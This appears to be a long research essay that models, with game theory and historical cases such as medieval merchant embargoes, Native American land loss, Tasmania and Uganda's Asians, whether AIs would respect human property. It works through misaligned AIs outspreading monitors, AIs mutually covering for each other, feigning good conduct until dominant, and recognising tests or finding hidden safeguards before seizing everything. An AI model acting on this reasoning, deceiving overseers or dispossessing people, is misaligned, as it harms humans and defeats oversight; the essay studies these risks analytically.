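But this answer has a limit, because k measures only how much robbing humans raises an AI's own risk of being robbed later. Suppose newer AIs would rob an obsolete AI with probability 0.9 if it had robbed humans and 0.8 if it hadn't. Then k is only 0.1, even though the obsolete AI is in great danger either way. Successors ruthless enough to exploit a bad precedent may also rob without one. The fear of being next deters robbery most when AIs expect their successors to follow whatever norm they inherit, good or bad.

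Jointly agreed robberies might also have a lower k than individual ones. An AI that robs humans on its own leaves the others guessing about its next target. If all the AIs negotiated how to divide the humans' holdings, the same agreement could reaffirm that each AI's own holdings were protected. Sharing the loot among ten AIs makes a robbery less tempting for each, but negotiating it openly might make it much less frightening. The numbers don't show which effect would be larger.

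A slow dispossession, for instance through a rising tax on idle land, could be even less alarming. Taking a tenth of the holdings at a time reduces both the gain and the alarm from each step. This makes dispossession easier only if the alarm falls by more than nine-tenths, which is quite possible with a tax because AIs could defend it as ordinary policy.

### Selection among AIs

The calculation of k assumes an AI that looks far ahead. At λ = 0.02, it becomes the weakest after 50 rounds on average, and in the meantime an AI that ignores the danger can grow using what it has stolen. Mohseni models this kind of competition between variants of AI. Each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources.

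The aligned variant keeps 1 − x. The misaligned variant keeps 1 − σq on average. The misaligned variant therefore spreads if

σq < x.

The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the share that aligned AIs leave to humans. Suppose that share is 25% and a misaligned AI loses half its resources when monitors catch it. If they catch 60% of misaligned AIs, the expected penalty is 30% and the misaligned variant dies out. If they catch 40%, the penalty is 20%, and even a few misaligned AIs will eventually take over.

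Mohseni's aligned AIs leave humans a share because they care about humans, but the growth equation doesn't include motives, so it would apply equally to AIs that respected human property for fear of being dispossessed next. That fear might be well founded over 50 rounds, but these AIs would still fall behind bolder ones unless somebody punished the bolder ones soon enough. Besides court penalties, Mohseni counts developers retiring a misbehaving system and customers leaving it, so a boycott by other AIs would also qualify.

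The monitors may themselves be AIs. Mohseni assumes that misaligned ones don't report each other, so detection falls as they become more common. If z is the misaligned share of the population and q₀ is the detection rate when z is 0, the detection rate becomes q₀(1 − z). This produces a tipping point at

z† = 1 − x / (σq₀).

Below it, misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over. With σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.9, the tipping point depends on how much the aligned AIs leave to humans:

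| Share left to humans | Misaligned share at which the norm collapses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 45% or more | misaligned variants always spread |

In this model, a small human share is much easier to defend than a large one. This supports Assadi's long-run picture but is less encouraging about the transition, when the human share is still large. The table also makes more precise Filan's worry that one successful seizure would weaken everybody else's restraint. In the model, a single robber does no lasting harm if most others still punish robbery, but a wave of robberies that pushed z past the tipping point would be irreversible.

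The tipping point also falls if detection becomes harder. With a quarter of resources going to humans, reducing q₀ from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the tipping point from 44% to 17%. If q₀ falls below 0.5, the misaligned variants spread from any starting point. Mohseni expects detection to get worse as AIs become more capable, partly because a capable AI may have reason to hide its abilities during tests.

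Mohseni also simulated a gradual shift from AI that depends heavily on humans to AI that doesn't need them. At the start, 80% of the AI population was almost perfectly aligned and 1% didn't care about humans at all. Only the almost perfectly aligned variants acted as monitors, and an AI they caught lost half its resources. The average human payoff fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way through the shift without selection, and 68%, 49% and 29% of the way through with slow, medium and fast selection. The parameters are illustrative, so the order of these figures is more informative than their exact values.

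AIs that care about humans can undermine one another in a different way. If several of them want humans to do well, each would rather the others provided the resources. Mohseni proves that, in equilibrium, an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The most generous AIs therefore grow most slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little to maintain humans' old standard of living on its own, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off, even if another AI is well aligned and generous.

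All of this depends on the assumption that AIs which keep more resources spread faster. Developers might prevent that by choosing which systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Mohseni accepts this and treats the developers' choices as another kind of penalty, one that works only while developers can tell the variants apart.

Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population they watch. Detection would then no longer fall as misaligned AIs became more common, so there would be no tipping point. But in the example where a quarter of resources go to humans and the penalty is one half, the outside monitors would still need to catch more than half of all misaligned AIs, however capable those AIs became.

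## One AI without peers: what is left of the incentive

Outside monitors can restrain an AI only if someone can act on what they find. An *AI without peers* is one AI, or one group of AIs acting as a unit, that no other party can resist or punish. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AI with roughly human-level general ability will be the only one that matters, because its arrival could crowd out investment in others. They would count even millions of copies as one decision-maker if the copies had identical goals and could coordinate. Such an AI would still have reason to fear humans, and would be without peers only once it could reliably overpower them too.

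### Removing the supports

In the repeated games above, a strong party holds back because others can punish it, it has further encounters ahead, and it needs what the others supply. In the first numerical example, honouring earned 3 per round, taking earned 10 once, and the punishment payoff was 1. Suppose sanctions accounted for half of the loss of 2 per round and lost supplies for the rest. If nobody can impose sanctions, the punishment payoff rises to 2, and the lowest discount factor at which honouring is the better choice rises from 0.78 to 0.88. If the AI also learns to make for itself what people used to supply, the punishment payoff reaches 3, and the AI loses nothing by taking, however patient it is.

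Assadi, Salib and Goldstein, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about a world of many AIs, but they largely agree that a lone AI that didn't need humans would have no self-interested reason to spare human property. They differ mainly on how likely such an AI is. Assadi thinks a sudden rise to dominance is unlikely, while Yudkowsky and Soares say the question is hard to judge.

Thompson disagrees, expecting a patient AI with no rivals to tax people instead. Such an AI would still depend on its taxpayers, so the disagreement is about whether it would ever stop needing them.

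### Taking everything at once

Observers protect the weak by making the AI's treatment of one owner affect its dealings with others. Suppose an AI deals with 100 owners, each on the terms of the first example, and all of them respond if it robs any one of them. By robbing one owner, it gains 7 once but then loses 2 per round with each of the 100, or 200 per round in total. It will hold back if its discount factor is at least 7/207, or about 0.03, so even a very impatient AI would leave the owners alone.

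If the AI can rob all 100 in the same round, it gains 700 and still loses 200 per round, so the threshold returns to 700/900, or 0.78, the same as with a single owner and nobody watching. The observers add no deterrence because the AI has robbed them too. If it also takes whatever they would have used to respond, it no longer loses the 200 per round, and the repeated game becomes a single encounter, with no later party for whom the AI needs a good reputation.

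An AI that fears observers may therefore seize holdings less often but more completely. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein expect that an AI that did attack would try to disable everyone who might strike back.

Anything that forces an AI to seize holdings in stages preserves part of the deterrent effect of having observers. If the AI could rob only 50 owners before the rest hid their goods and stopped trading, it would gain 350 and lose 200 per round, and the threshold would be 0.64. Holdings that are scattered, offline or under physical control are harder to seize all at once than accounts and shares. Slowing the AI down helps only while the remaining owners can still do something it would mind.

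### What a defaulter can do with the money it kept

A large seizure may also give the strong party the means to live without the people it robbed. Economists met this problem when studying loans to governments. A lender usually can't seize much from a foreign state that refuses to pay, and one explanation for why states repay anyway was that a defaulter would lose its reputation and never be able to borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt* (a 1988 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1989), Bulow and Rogoff argued that this threat can't support any lending.

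For example, suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years. It borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in the following good year. One good year, instead of repaying, it deposits 9.09 of the 11 abroad at 10% interest and spends the other 1.91. By the next bad year the deposit has grown to 10, the amount it used to borrow. It can do the same in every later good year, so it is as well protected against bad harvests as before and has an extra 1.91 to spend every second year. It no longer needs to borrow, and because lenders foresee this, they never make the first loan.

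Real harvests are less predictable, so Bulow and Rogoff let the country buy insurance instead, paying in advance for a contract that pays out when times are bad. An insurer has no reason to refuse a customer with a bad record who pays up front. Let W be the market value of all the country's future output and D its debt, and let k be the smallest fraction such that D never exceeds kW. The country waits until its debt is close to that ceiling, defaults, and uses the payment it owed to buy contracts that will pay it kW − D. This amount can't be negative, so the country never has to promise future payments to anyone. In each later year, it saves k times that year's output by keeping up the insurance instead of the old loan. Default is therefore profitable unless k is 0, which means there was no debt to begin with.

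Lending becomes possible if creditors can punish a country directly for defaulting, for instance by obstructing its trade. Bulow and Rogoff proved that the debt can then be no larger than the present value of those penalties. If the penalties have a present value of 5, the country can borrow at most 5, even with a good repayment record.

The proof requires that the defaulter can hold assets abroad and that foreign courts protect them. Bulow and Rogoff think real governments can't default and switch to insurance because their creditors would seize those assets, which is a legal sanction, not a reputational one. They also left open what happens when a government has private information about its economy. A default that damaged a country's reputation in other matters and set off a trade war could support some lending, but only up to the cost of the trade war.

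For an AI, the equivalent of the unpaid debt is productive capital. Suppose it pays people 4 per round for electricity and chips that are worth 7 to it, which leaves it the usual 3. If it could seize the power stations and chip factories and run them for 5 per round, its punishment payoff would be 2, and it would hold back if it were patient enough. If it could run them for 4 or less, its punishment payoff would be at least 3, and it would have no reason to hold back. People could refuse to trade with it after the seizure, but it would already have its own supply of electricity and chips. It would be in a stronger position than the defaulting country, which still needed honest bankers and insurers.

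The threat to stop trading still restrains an AI if people supply something it can't seize, such as skills it can neither copy nor compel. An AI facing such people resembles a country that can't hold assets abroad, and its restraint is limited in the same way as lending to that country. As in Mohseni's exchange condition, the limit depends on what the AI would actually lose if trade stopped, and a history of honest dealing does not raise it.

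### Good conduct on the way to dominance

People will probably have dealt with an AI for years before it is strong enough to take everything. In the trust game, the ordinary type honoured the first 16 parties because it had more to gain from later ones. The prospect of dominance makes this incentive much stronger. Suppose an AI expects to be beyond anyone's reach in ten years, when a complete seizure would be worth 1,000 to it, and any theft before then would get it shut down. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the later seizure is worth about 349 today, so the AI would turn down even a theft worth 300 now. An AI that hopes to take more eventually will be more careful with other people's property in the meantime.

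A clean record is stronger evidence that an AI is committed to honouring people's holdings when an AI without that commitment would have failed to honour them more often. Suppose people start with a probability of 0.1 that the AI is committed and then watch it honour their holdings in each of 500 rounds.

| Chance per round that an ordinary AI slips | Belief in commitment after 500 clean rounds |
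|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 94% |

A record of good conduct is informative when the AI is clumsy or impatient. It becomes less informative as AIs grow more capable and make fewer mistakes, and it is least informative for an AI capable enough to become dominant. The most revealing evidence would be how such an AI behaves when it believes it could win, but nobody can safely test this unless the belief is false and the AI can't tell.

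Fear that people would shut it down before it was ready might tempt such an AI to move early. Salib and Goldstein hope to defuse this conflict through trade. But if trade removed that fear and the AI still expected to become dominant, the AI would also lose a reason to reveal its intentions while people could still respond.

### An AI that is not sure it has won

The argument so far assumes that an AI knows when it has become dominant. In Salib and Goldstein's table, the AI gets 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from an unopposed attack. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, it should attack only if it is more than 60% sure of success.

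The AI could also win but suffer heavy losses. In the AXRP interview, Assadi pointed out that weaker groups, such as insurgents, often do serious damage in wars they can't win. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property became, the more there would be for humans to destroy, although AIs might also be much better at protecting it. On Salib and Goldstein's figures, humans would have to destroy at least 2,000 of the 5,000 payoff from a certain victory to make it no better than peace.

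Doubt of this kind may delay a seizure without preventing it. An AI that is 90% sure of success can expect 4,500 from attacking. If it expects to be 99% sure next year, waiting is worth 4,950 discounted by a year, so it waits if its annual discount factor is above 0.91. The AI becomes more dangerous as its doubts fade, and they would restrain it permanently only if it could never resolve them. People might keep some safeguards secret, or run tests so realistic that the AI could never be confident an opportunity was real, but an AI far more capable than its overseers might find the safeguards and recognize the tests.

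An AI could also be unsure whether it still needed people. If it seized the chip factories and found that it couldn't maintain them, it might be unable to undo the mistake. It could largely resolve this uncertainty in advance by building its own factory and running it without human help. People might take this as a warning, though an ordinary company would also have good commercial reasons to build such a factory.

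### Observers it cannot rule out

Even an AI that had defeated everyone on Earth might be unsure whether it was living in a computer simulation. An AI with that doubt couldn't rule out that the simulation's builders were testing how it treats the weak and would reward or punish it accordingly. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea of using this doubt to protect humans to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson.

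In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Bostrom (2024) considers a wider range of observers. He uses *cosmic host* to mean whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole, which might include the builders of a simulation, advanced civilisations in a very large universe, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists and may support norms of conduct, much as countries do. Bostrom is mainly concerned with how humans should design AI, but he expects a superintelligence to follow such norms insofar as it has prudential reasons to.

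These observers might influence an AI even if they could never reach it. Bostrom suggests that they could affect something the AI cares about in places they control, depending on how they predict it behaves. For instance, an AI that wanted paperclips to exist, no matter where, might benefit if a distant civilisation made some on behalf of AIs it predicted would be considerate. The two might also meet later. The AI's reputation would then rest on a prediction of its conduct, so nobody would need to have observed it.

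A small chance of being watched could be enough. Suppose an AI would gain 10 by seizing everything humans own and lose 10,000 if an unseen observer punished it. If ε is the probability of that punishment, seizing is worth

10 − 10,000ε,

which is negative when ε is greater than 0.001. An AI that put the chance at one in 500 would leave humans alone. The required probability is lower still if humans need very little. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests that the winner of a conflict should spare at least 0.0000001% of its universe for the loser. If the winner would otherwise be risking everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of punishment would justify that.

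Nobody knows what such observers would reward. Let ε′ be the chance that an observer would pay the AI 10,000 for seizing everything. The AI then holds back only if ε − ε′ is greater than 0.001. If ε is 0.003 and ε′ is 0.0025, it takes the holdings, although the chance of punishment is three times the level that seemed sufficient before. If ε′ were larger than ε, the AI would have a reason to seize the holdings even if it had no use for them. The argument therefore works only if the AI has a reason to think that observers favour restraint, and the size of the stakes is not such a reason.

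Some possible observers would have no obvious reason to reward kindness. *Our Reality* imagines that a paperclip-maximising AI is simulating us to find out what kinds of rival it may meet in space, so it would want to know what the AIs we build are really like. Other observers might not respond at all. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom from early 2026, describes advanced civilisations that don't care what happens elsewhere, hide for fear of attack, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. It also points out that Bostrom's argument depends on several assumptions all being true, including that such civilisations can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the wider universe, and that an AI could discover those preferences.

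There may still be reasons to expect the norm to favour restraint. The same critique proposes principles that cooperative civilisations might converge on, such as giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters and avoiding irreversible destruction. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* explores whether, if very different intelligent beings each tried to give the same answer to a moral question as the others, they would converge because successful civilisations face similar pressures. But a commenter on that post objects that "stealing is bad" combines two questions. Civilisations might agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. This is the exclusion argument on a larger scale, and a dominant AI could keep a good reputation among its distant equals while taking everything from humans.

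A commenter on *Alignment by default* notes that a tiny chance of being simulated could be outweighed by a tiny chance that surviving humans would fight back, perhaps by building another AI. The commenter adds that this doesn't apply to an AI that expects to take complete control quickly. If so, a barely dominant AI would have more reason to eliminate humans than an overwhelmingly strong one.

Uncertainty about observers may protect human lives more than human holdings. A dominant AI could postpone an irreversible act, such as killing people, while it looked for evidence of observers. If it expected an answer within one round and its discount factor were 0.99, waiting would reduce the gain of 10 by only about 0.1, and a one-in-100,000 chance of punishment would be enough to make it wait. It would not need to know in advance which conduct observers preferred, as long as it could still act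 later. But this gives it no reason to leave people their land or factories, which it could take now and return later. The protection might also be temporary, since the AI might eventually find out whether observers exist. Bostrom similarly suggests that humanity's prudential reasons to follow cosmic norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

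Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes deliberately instilling the belief in watchers. The proposal draws on forensic psychology, where Habdank finds that psychopathic people behave less antisocially if they have internalised a belief that someone is always watching and that consequences are inevitable. Training could specify what the watchers are supposed to want, which would solve the problem of the unknown norm. But people's safety would then depend on a belief that the AI might later examine and reject.

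### Copies and successors

An AI might also create its own audience by copying itself or building successors. Copies that all worked towards the same end would have no reason to fear one another, so it would not alarm them if the AI robbed humans. The AI would have to worry about its reputation only if the copies developed different goals, or if it couldn't be sure of controlling its successors.

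Thompson mentions a 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that even a paperclip-maximising AI might hold back from seizing all resources. It would have to delegate the work to other AIs, and if it couldn't control them it might prefer not to try. Thompson's own models assume an AI strong enough to control its helpers. Gans's argument doesn't involve reputation, and it protects humans only if robbing them requires helpers more capable than the AI is willing to build.

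Reputation could matter if each generation of AIs expected to retire and leave a stronger one in charge. Suppose each generation retires with holdings worth 100 to it, and while in power could gain 40 by robbing its predecessor. The rule is to spare a predecessor that obeyed this same rule and rob one that didn't. A generation that spares an obedient predecessor gives up 40 now but keeps its own 100 in the next round, so it obeys if its discount factor is at least 0.4. The threat is credible because the punisher gains by punishing, unlike Colin in Aumann's game.

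The rule could also cover humans. If robbing them would bring the first dominant generation another 30, it would have to give up 70 in total, and its threshold would rise to 0.7. A patient AI might accept this, but it would prefer a rule that protected only retired AIs. Its successors might not agree, since they could gain 40 by treating the robbery of humans as a breach and robbing the first generation in return. The first generation would have reason to worry about this unless it could train its successors to accept the narrower rule. It would therefore have less reason to care how they viewed its treatment of humans if it was better at passing on its values.

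Either rule also requires that no generation knows it is the last. An AI that had reached the best possible design and expected no successor would have nothing to lose by robbing the generation before it. That generation would expect to be robbed however it behaved, so it would have no reason to follow the rule either, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first dominant AI, as it did with the chain store's threats.

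## Historical evidence: how strong powers treated weaker owners

Strong parties have often been able to take what weaker owners had, but they sometimes held back. What restrained them? And did robbing outsiders make property less secure among the robbers, as Assadi would predict but Yudkowsky and Soares would not?

### Merchants in foreign cities

Medieval merchants abroad had little protection beyond what the local ruler chose to provide. In about 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused a local trader of not repaying a loan, and English merchants then beat the Flemings there and stole their money, silver and goods. King Edward I complained in 1283 that such insecurity kept foreign merchants away, to the whole kingdom's loss. Rulers therefore had a reason to protect visitors, and the basic condition suggests that a patient ruler would do so.

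Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that this reason weakens as trade grows. A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out their model. Suppose 100 equal traders visit a city each year and together do business worth 100. The city takes 10 in tax and spends 5 of it on protecting them. If it leaves one trader unprotected, it saves 0.05 once, and that trader never returns. But a city that already has as much trade as it can usefully handle loses little, because the other traders take over most of the lost business. If losing 1% of the traders reduces trade by only 0.01%, the city loses 0.0005 a year. It will protect that trader only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.99.

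In the full model, each trader is a vanishingly small part of the total, and no δ below 1 is high enough. Let f(x) be the value of trade with x traders, x\* the number of traders at which that value peaks, τ the tax rate, and c what the city spends on protection per unit of trade. If the city cheats a share ε of the traders in the first year and is honest from then on, it earns at least

f(x\*)(τ − c(1 − ε)) + [δ / (1 − δ)](τ − c) f(x\*(1 − ε)).

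Raising ε slightly above 0 changes this total at the rate

c f(x\*) − [δ / (1 − δ)](τ − c) x\* f′(x\*).

The slope f′(x\*) is 0 at the peak, so only the gain from cheating remains. Word of mouth doesn't help if each victim's story reaches only a fixed number of other traders, because the loss is still negligible when multiplied by that number.

An embargo by all the traders does solve the problem. Even if the city cheats everyone at once, it saves c per unit of trade in one year and loses τ − c in every later year. So it doesn't cheat if δ is at least c/τ, which is 0.5 in the example.

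An embargo is harder to maintain than to announce. Once most traders have left, each one who comes back brings the city a lot of business, so the city has good reason to treat that trader well. Traders who know this may return, and the embargo may fail. Guilds therefore needed power over their own members. Many had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, which a member could lose by breaking an embargo. During one embargo on the Russian city of Novgorod, the penalty was death. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord) proposes a milder solution. In its model, individual merchants have no incentive to break the embargo if the guild demands compensation from the ruler.

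The clearest test comes from Bruges, where German merchants and most of the other foreigners moved their trade to a nearby town in 1280 to protest their treatment. They came back two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but went on mistreating the Germans. The Germans' office in the city had no authority over merchants back home, who might break an embargo by coming to trade.

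The German towns soon gained that authority. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns cut off Norway's food imports and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every German trading office abroad. Famine forced Norway to make amends. In 1307, the Germans imposed an embargo on Bruges without the other foreign merchants, and the city gave in after two years. In 1358, Bruges tried to break another embargo by offering Cologne special privileges. Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

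Bruges began to respect the Germans' rights when they learned to act together, as the model predicts. The episode is less encouraging for Assadi, because the Italians and Spaniards, who had joined the protest of 1280, did not leave when Bruges went back to cheating only the Germans. They apparently trusted their own organisations to keep them safe.

Some embargoes punished a ruler without changing how his city treated merchants. The ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa responded with an embargo. Four years later, he promised compensation and the traders returned, but people there robbed them again and killed many of them. A later ruler invited the Italians back but couldn't give them the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away.

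Some economic historians reject this account of the guilds. They point out that a trading centre often hosted half a dozen foreign guilds, which fought one another for privileges from the ruler. Their rivalry made trade more dangerous, and it made a joint boycott unlikely if the ruler cheated only one guild. The way Bruges singled out the Germans also fits this objection.

On either account, merchants had two advantages that many weak owners lack. Rulers wanted their trade, and they could keep their goods at home.

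### Raid or trade on the American frontier

Native Americans could not move their land out of reach. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) treats the conflict over that land as a choice between fighting and negotiating. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides can gain by agreeing on roughly the division a war would have produced.

Suppose some land is worth 10, and both sides expect the settlers to win 8 of it in a war. The war would cost the settlers 3 and the tribe 1. The settlers can then expect 5 from fighting and the tribe 1, so both prefer any peaceful division that leaves the tribe between 1 and 5.

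If taxpayers elsewhere cover the settlers' war costs, the settlers expect 8 from fighting, and the tribe can keep at most 2. This also makes the settlers' mistakes more dangerous. Suppose they wrongly expect to win all the land. If they pay for the war themselves, they expect 7 from fighting and will still accept a treaty that gives them between 7 and 9. If others pay, they expect 10, and the tribe won't agree to a treaty that gives them that much.

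Anderson and McChesney used this reasoning to explain why treaties gave way to battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of their counts. United States treaties with tribes far outnumbered battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but between 1840 and 1870 there were more battles than treaties. After the Civil War enlarged the army, battles became far more frequent and the government stopped signing treaties. The military historian Russell Weigley counted 943 engagements between 1865 and 1898. Tierney links the change to the standing army that emerged from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Settlers who wanted land had usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but now they could lobby Washington to send troops, whose officers gained promotion by fighting.

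The timing fits, but the settler population also grew, and the frontier reached the Plains, where nomadic tribes often had no leader who could commit everyone to a treaty. Militias had also fought terrible wars. King Philip's War of the 1670s damaged or destroyed over half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men.

The early treaties were not free bargains either. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that colonists and later the United States simply took land in whatever way was cheapest for them. War was expensive. By the end of the 18th century, Americans outnumbered Native Americans east of the Mississippi by at least 20 to 1, yet northern tribes crushed two American expeditions in 1790 and 1791. George Washington had advised Congress in 1783 that the only thing to be won from an Indian war was the soil, which could be bought for less. The government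 therefore bought it, with the help of bluffs, bribes, fraud and threats. Kades illustrates the bargaining with a small game:

| | Tribe is tough | Tribe is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States is tough | US 2, tribe 0 (war) | US 9, tribe 1 |
| United States is conciliatory | US 3, tribe 7 | US 5, tribe 5 |

If either side can convince the other that it will stay tough, the other does best to give way. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, with the tribe receiving 7 in one and 1 in the other. The United States was better at bluffing and at dividing its opponents, so the tribes usually ended up closer to 1. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. The tribes' ability to fight spared them many wars without getting them a fair price.

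The tribes' position also worsened without any fighting. According to Kades, New England's Native population fell from about 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 in 1675, mostly because of European diseases, and settlers' farms drove away the game that tribes depended on. Carlos, Feir and Redish note in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that recent scholars think earlier accounts overstated the effect of disease. The paper also finds that even light settlement nearby sped up the transfer of land, and that treaty terms grew worse for the tribes over time. An agreement that reflected the balance of power at signing gave a tribe little protection once that balance shifted.

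Native Americans were safer where Europeans needed them. The French in North America lived largely by the fur trade, and Native trappers were far more skilled at it than they were. The British wanted to clear the forests and farm. Kades suggests this difference as one reason the French had more peaceful relations with the tribes, which fits Salib and Goldstein's argument well. It is also a warning, since the British had little use for people whose skill was hunting in those forests.

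### Secure property among the takers

Americans respected one another's property while they seized Indigenous land across the continent. Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that no country had a keener love of property than the United States. He had earlier written of its treatment of the Indians that one could not "destroy men with more respect for the laws of humanity". Carlos and colleagues argue that the two developments were linked, and that settlers' property rights grew stronger as the country increasingly disregarded Indigenous ones.

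European powers had even agreed that the nation that discovered a territory had title to it against all other European nations. They often broke this rule, but Kades thinks it prevented some conflicts. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court described it as a rule Europeans had made to regulate their own claims. The court also held that only the government could buy land from a tribe, so settlers could not bid against one another and push up the price. In Mohseni's model, competition among AIs raises what humans can earn, but the ruling shows that strong parties can prevent such competition by law.

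The California gold rush is a smaller example. Kades cites a study by the economist John Umbeck of mining camps where thousands of armed men worked without officials to keep order. Violence among them was rare, and they divided the ground into claims of roughly equal value, because guns had made them about equally dangerous. The miners did not extend this respect to the Native people who had owned the land before them. Killing, disease and hunger reduced California's Native population from perhaps 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 in 1870.

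These cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's point that strong parties can maintain stable property rights among themselves while robbing outsiders. But the settlers' titles came from their own governments, so taking tribal land didn't cast doubt on those titles. AIs that held property under human law would, at least at first, depend on the same legal system as human owners, so taking human property could cast doubt on the AIs' own titles.

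### What it cost to break treaties with the Cherokee

The Cherokee had come closest of any tribe to joining the Americans' political and economic order. President Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which needed much less land than hunting, and give up the rest of their land. On AXRP, Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale", in which a tribe gave up most of its land in return for ploughs, training and recognised borders around what remained. Crepelle (2025) writes that by the early 1800s the Cherokee had a European-style farm economy and a literacy rate three times that of their white neighbours. In 1827, they adopted a western-style constitution.

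The Cherokee constitution asserted sovereignty, which infuriated Georgia, and the state extended its own laws over Cherokee territory. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, supported removing the Cherokee and ignored a Supreme Court ruling in their favour. In 1838, soldiers began forcing them west. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 4,000 of the 16,000 who began the journey died.

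Assadi argues that Indian removal was not in the Americans' own interest, because it made the later Indian Wars worse. Other tribes had watched the government break its treaties with the Cherokee and had little reason to trust it. If Assadi is right, a reputation for breaking treaties did the government serious harm despite its strength, and a more calculating government would have shown restraint.

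The evidence for this is weak. By Tierney's account, treaties still far outnumbered battles in the 1830s, the decade of removal. The government went on signing treaties with western tribes for another three decades, until Congress ended the practice in 1871. If distrust had made tribes hold out for more, the government should have had to offer better terms, but Carlos and colleagues found that the terms got worse. Distrust might instead have led tribes to fight when they would otherwise have signed. But western tribes also saw the government break promises to them, so it is hard to tell how much the fate of the Cherokee added to their distrust. A survey of historians of American foreign relations ranked removal as the country's sixth-worst foreign policy decision, but that doesn't show that the government lost credibility because of it.

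The clearest harm to the United States came from resistance to removal itself. The Seminoles of Florida fought from 1835 to 1842, and about 1,500 American servicemen died. A strong power therefore has reason to fear resistance from the people it dispossesses, but the war is not evidence that breaking a promise to one tribe changed how others behaved.

A bad reputation also does a strong power little harm when the weaker side can't act on it. In the trust game, a weak party that distrusts the strong one withholds its holdings. But a tribe that distrusted the United States couldn't keep its land out of the army's reach. It could only choose between a treaty it didn't believe in and a war it would probably lose.

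White Georgians had little reason to fear that the state would take their land too. Georgia gave out Cherokee land by lottery in 1832, years before most of the Cherokee had left, and the winners held it under state law. The lottery gave many citizens a chance to win land, which created a large group with an interest in defending the new titles.

Assadi also blames the government for failing to keep settlers off Cherokee land. On AXRP, Filan answered that the United States could hardly have policed Andrew Jackson. The settlers who moved in early went further than the law allowed and gained by it, much like the AIs that spread in Mohseni's model when nobody punishes them soon enough.

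### Tasmania

The Aboriginal Tasmanians had even less to bargain with. Rising seas cut their island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. When the British settled it in 1803, the Tasmanians lived in small groups with very simple tools. Assadi considers their fate the most plausible case of a total expropriation that clearly benefited those who carried it out.

The colonists wanted Tasmania's grasslands for sheep. They had convicts to work their farms, so they had little need for Aboriginal labour. As the farms spread in the 1820s, Aboriginal Tasmanians fought back and killed more than 200 colonists, while colonists killed many more of them. In 1830, the governor, George Arthur, sent over 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. The operation captured almost nobody, but the government soon moved most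 of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island. Only 47 of those at the settlement were still alive in 1847. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

The Tasmanians could hurt the colonists, but they supplied almost nothing the colonists wanted to keep receiving. Their attacks made it harder for the colonists to live beside them, which gave the colonists a further reason to remove all the Tasmanians. A threat protects a weaker party only if the stronger party can expect the threat to stop when it behaves well and can't remove the threat by force.

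Assadi goes too far in saying that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur sent to make contact with them, persuaded group after group to come in, and some of them believed he had promised that they could return to their own country. Arthur later wrote that it had been a mistake not to make a treaty when the colony began. The British could have looked for someone to bargain with much earlier, but they had little incentive to do so until the fighting became serious.

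Disapproval from a distance also did little to help. In 1830, George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, warned Arthur that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave a lasting stain on the British government's character. But Murray was thousands of miles away, and nobody could punish the colonists for damaging that reputation. The colonists' own land grants remained secure under British law.

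### Uganda's Asians

In Uganda, the victims lived under the same law as the people who took their property. In August 1972, President Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asian minority 90 days to leave. More than 50,000 left. Most came from families that had migrated from British India, and they ran much of Uganda's trade and industry. Amin's government reallocated 5,655 of their firms, farms and estates, nearly all to individuals, many of whom were soldiers or political allies with no business experience.

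Uganda's total output fell by about 5% between 1972 and 1975. Manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds, from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979. The expulsion was one of several causes. Amin's regime also killed many educated Ugandans, an economic union with Kenya and Tanzania collapsed in 1977, and a war with Tanzania ended his rule in 1979.

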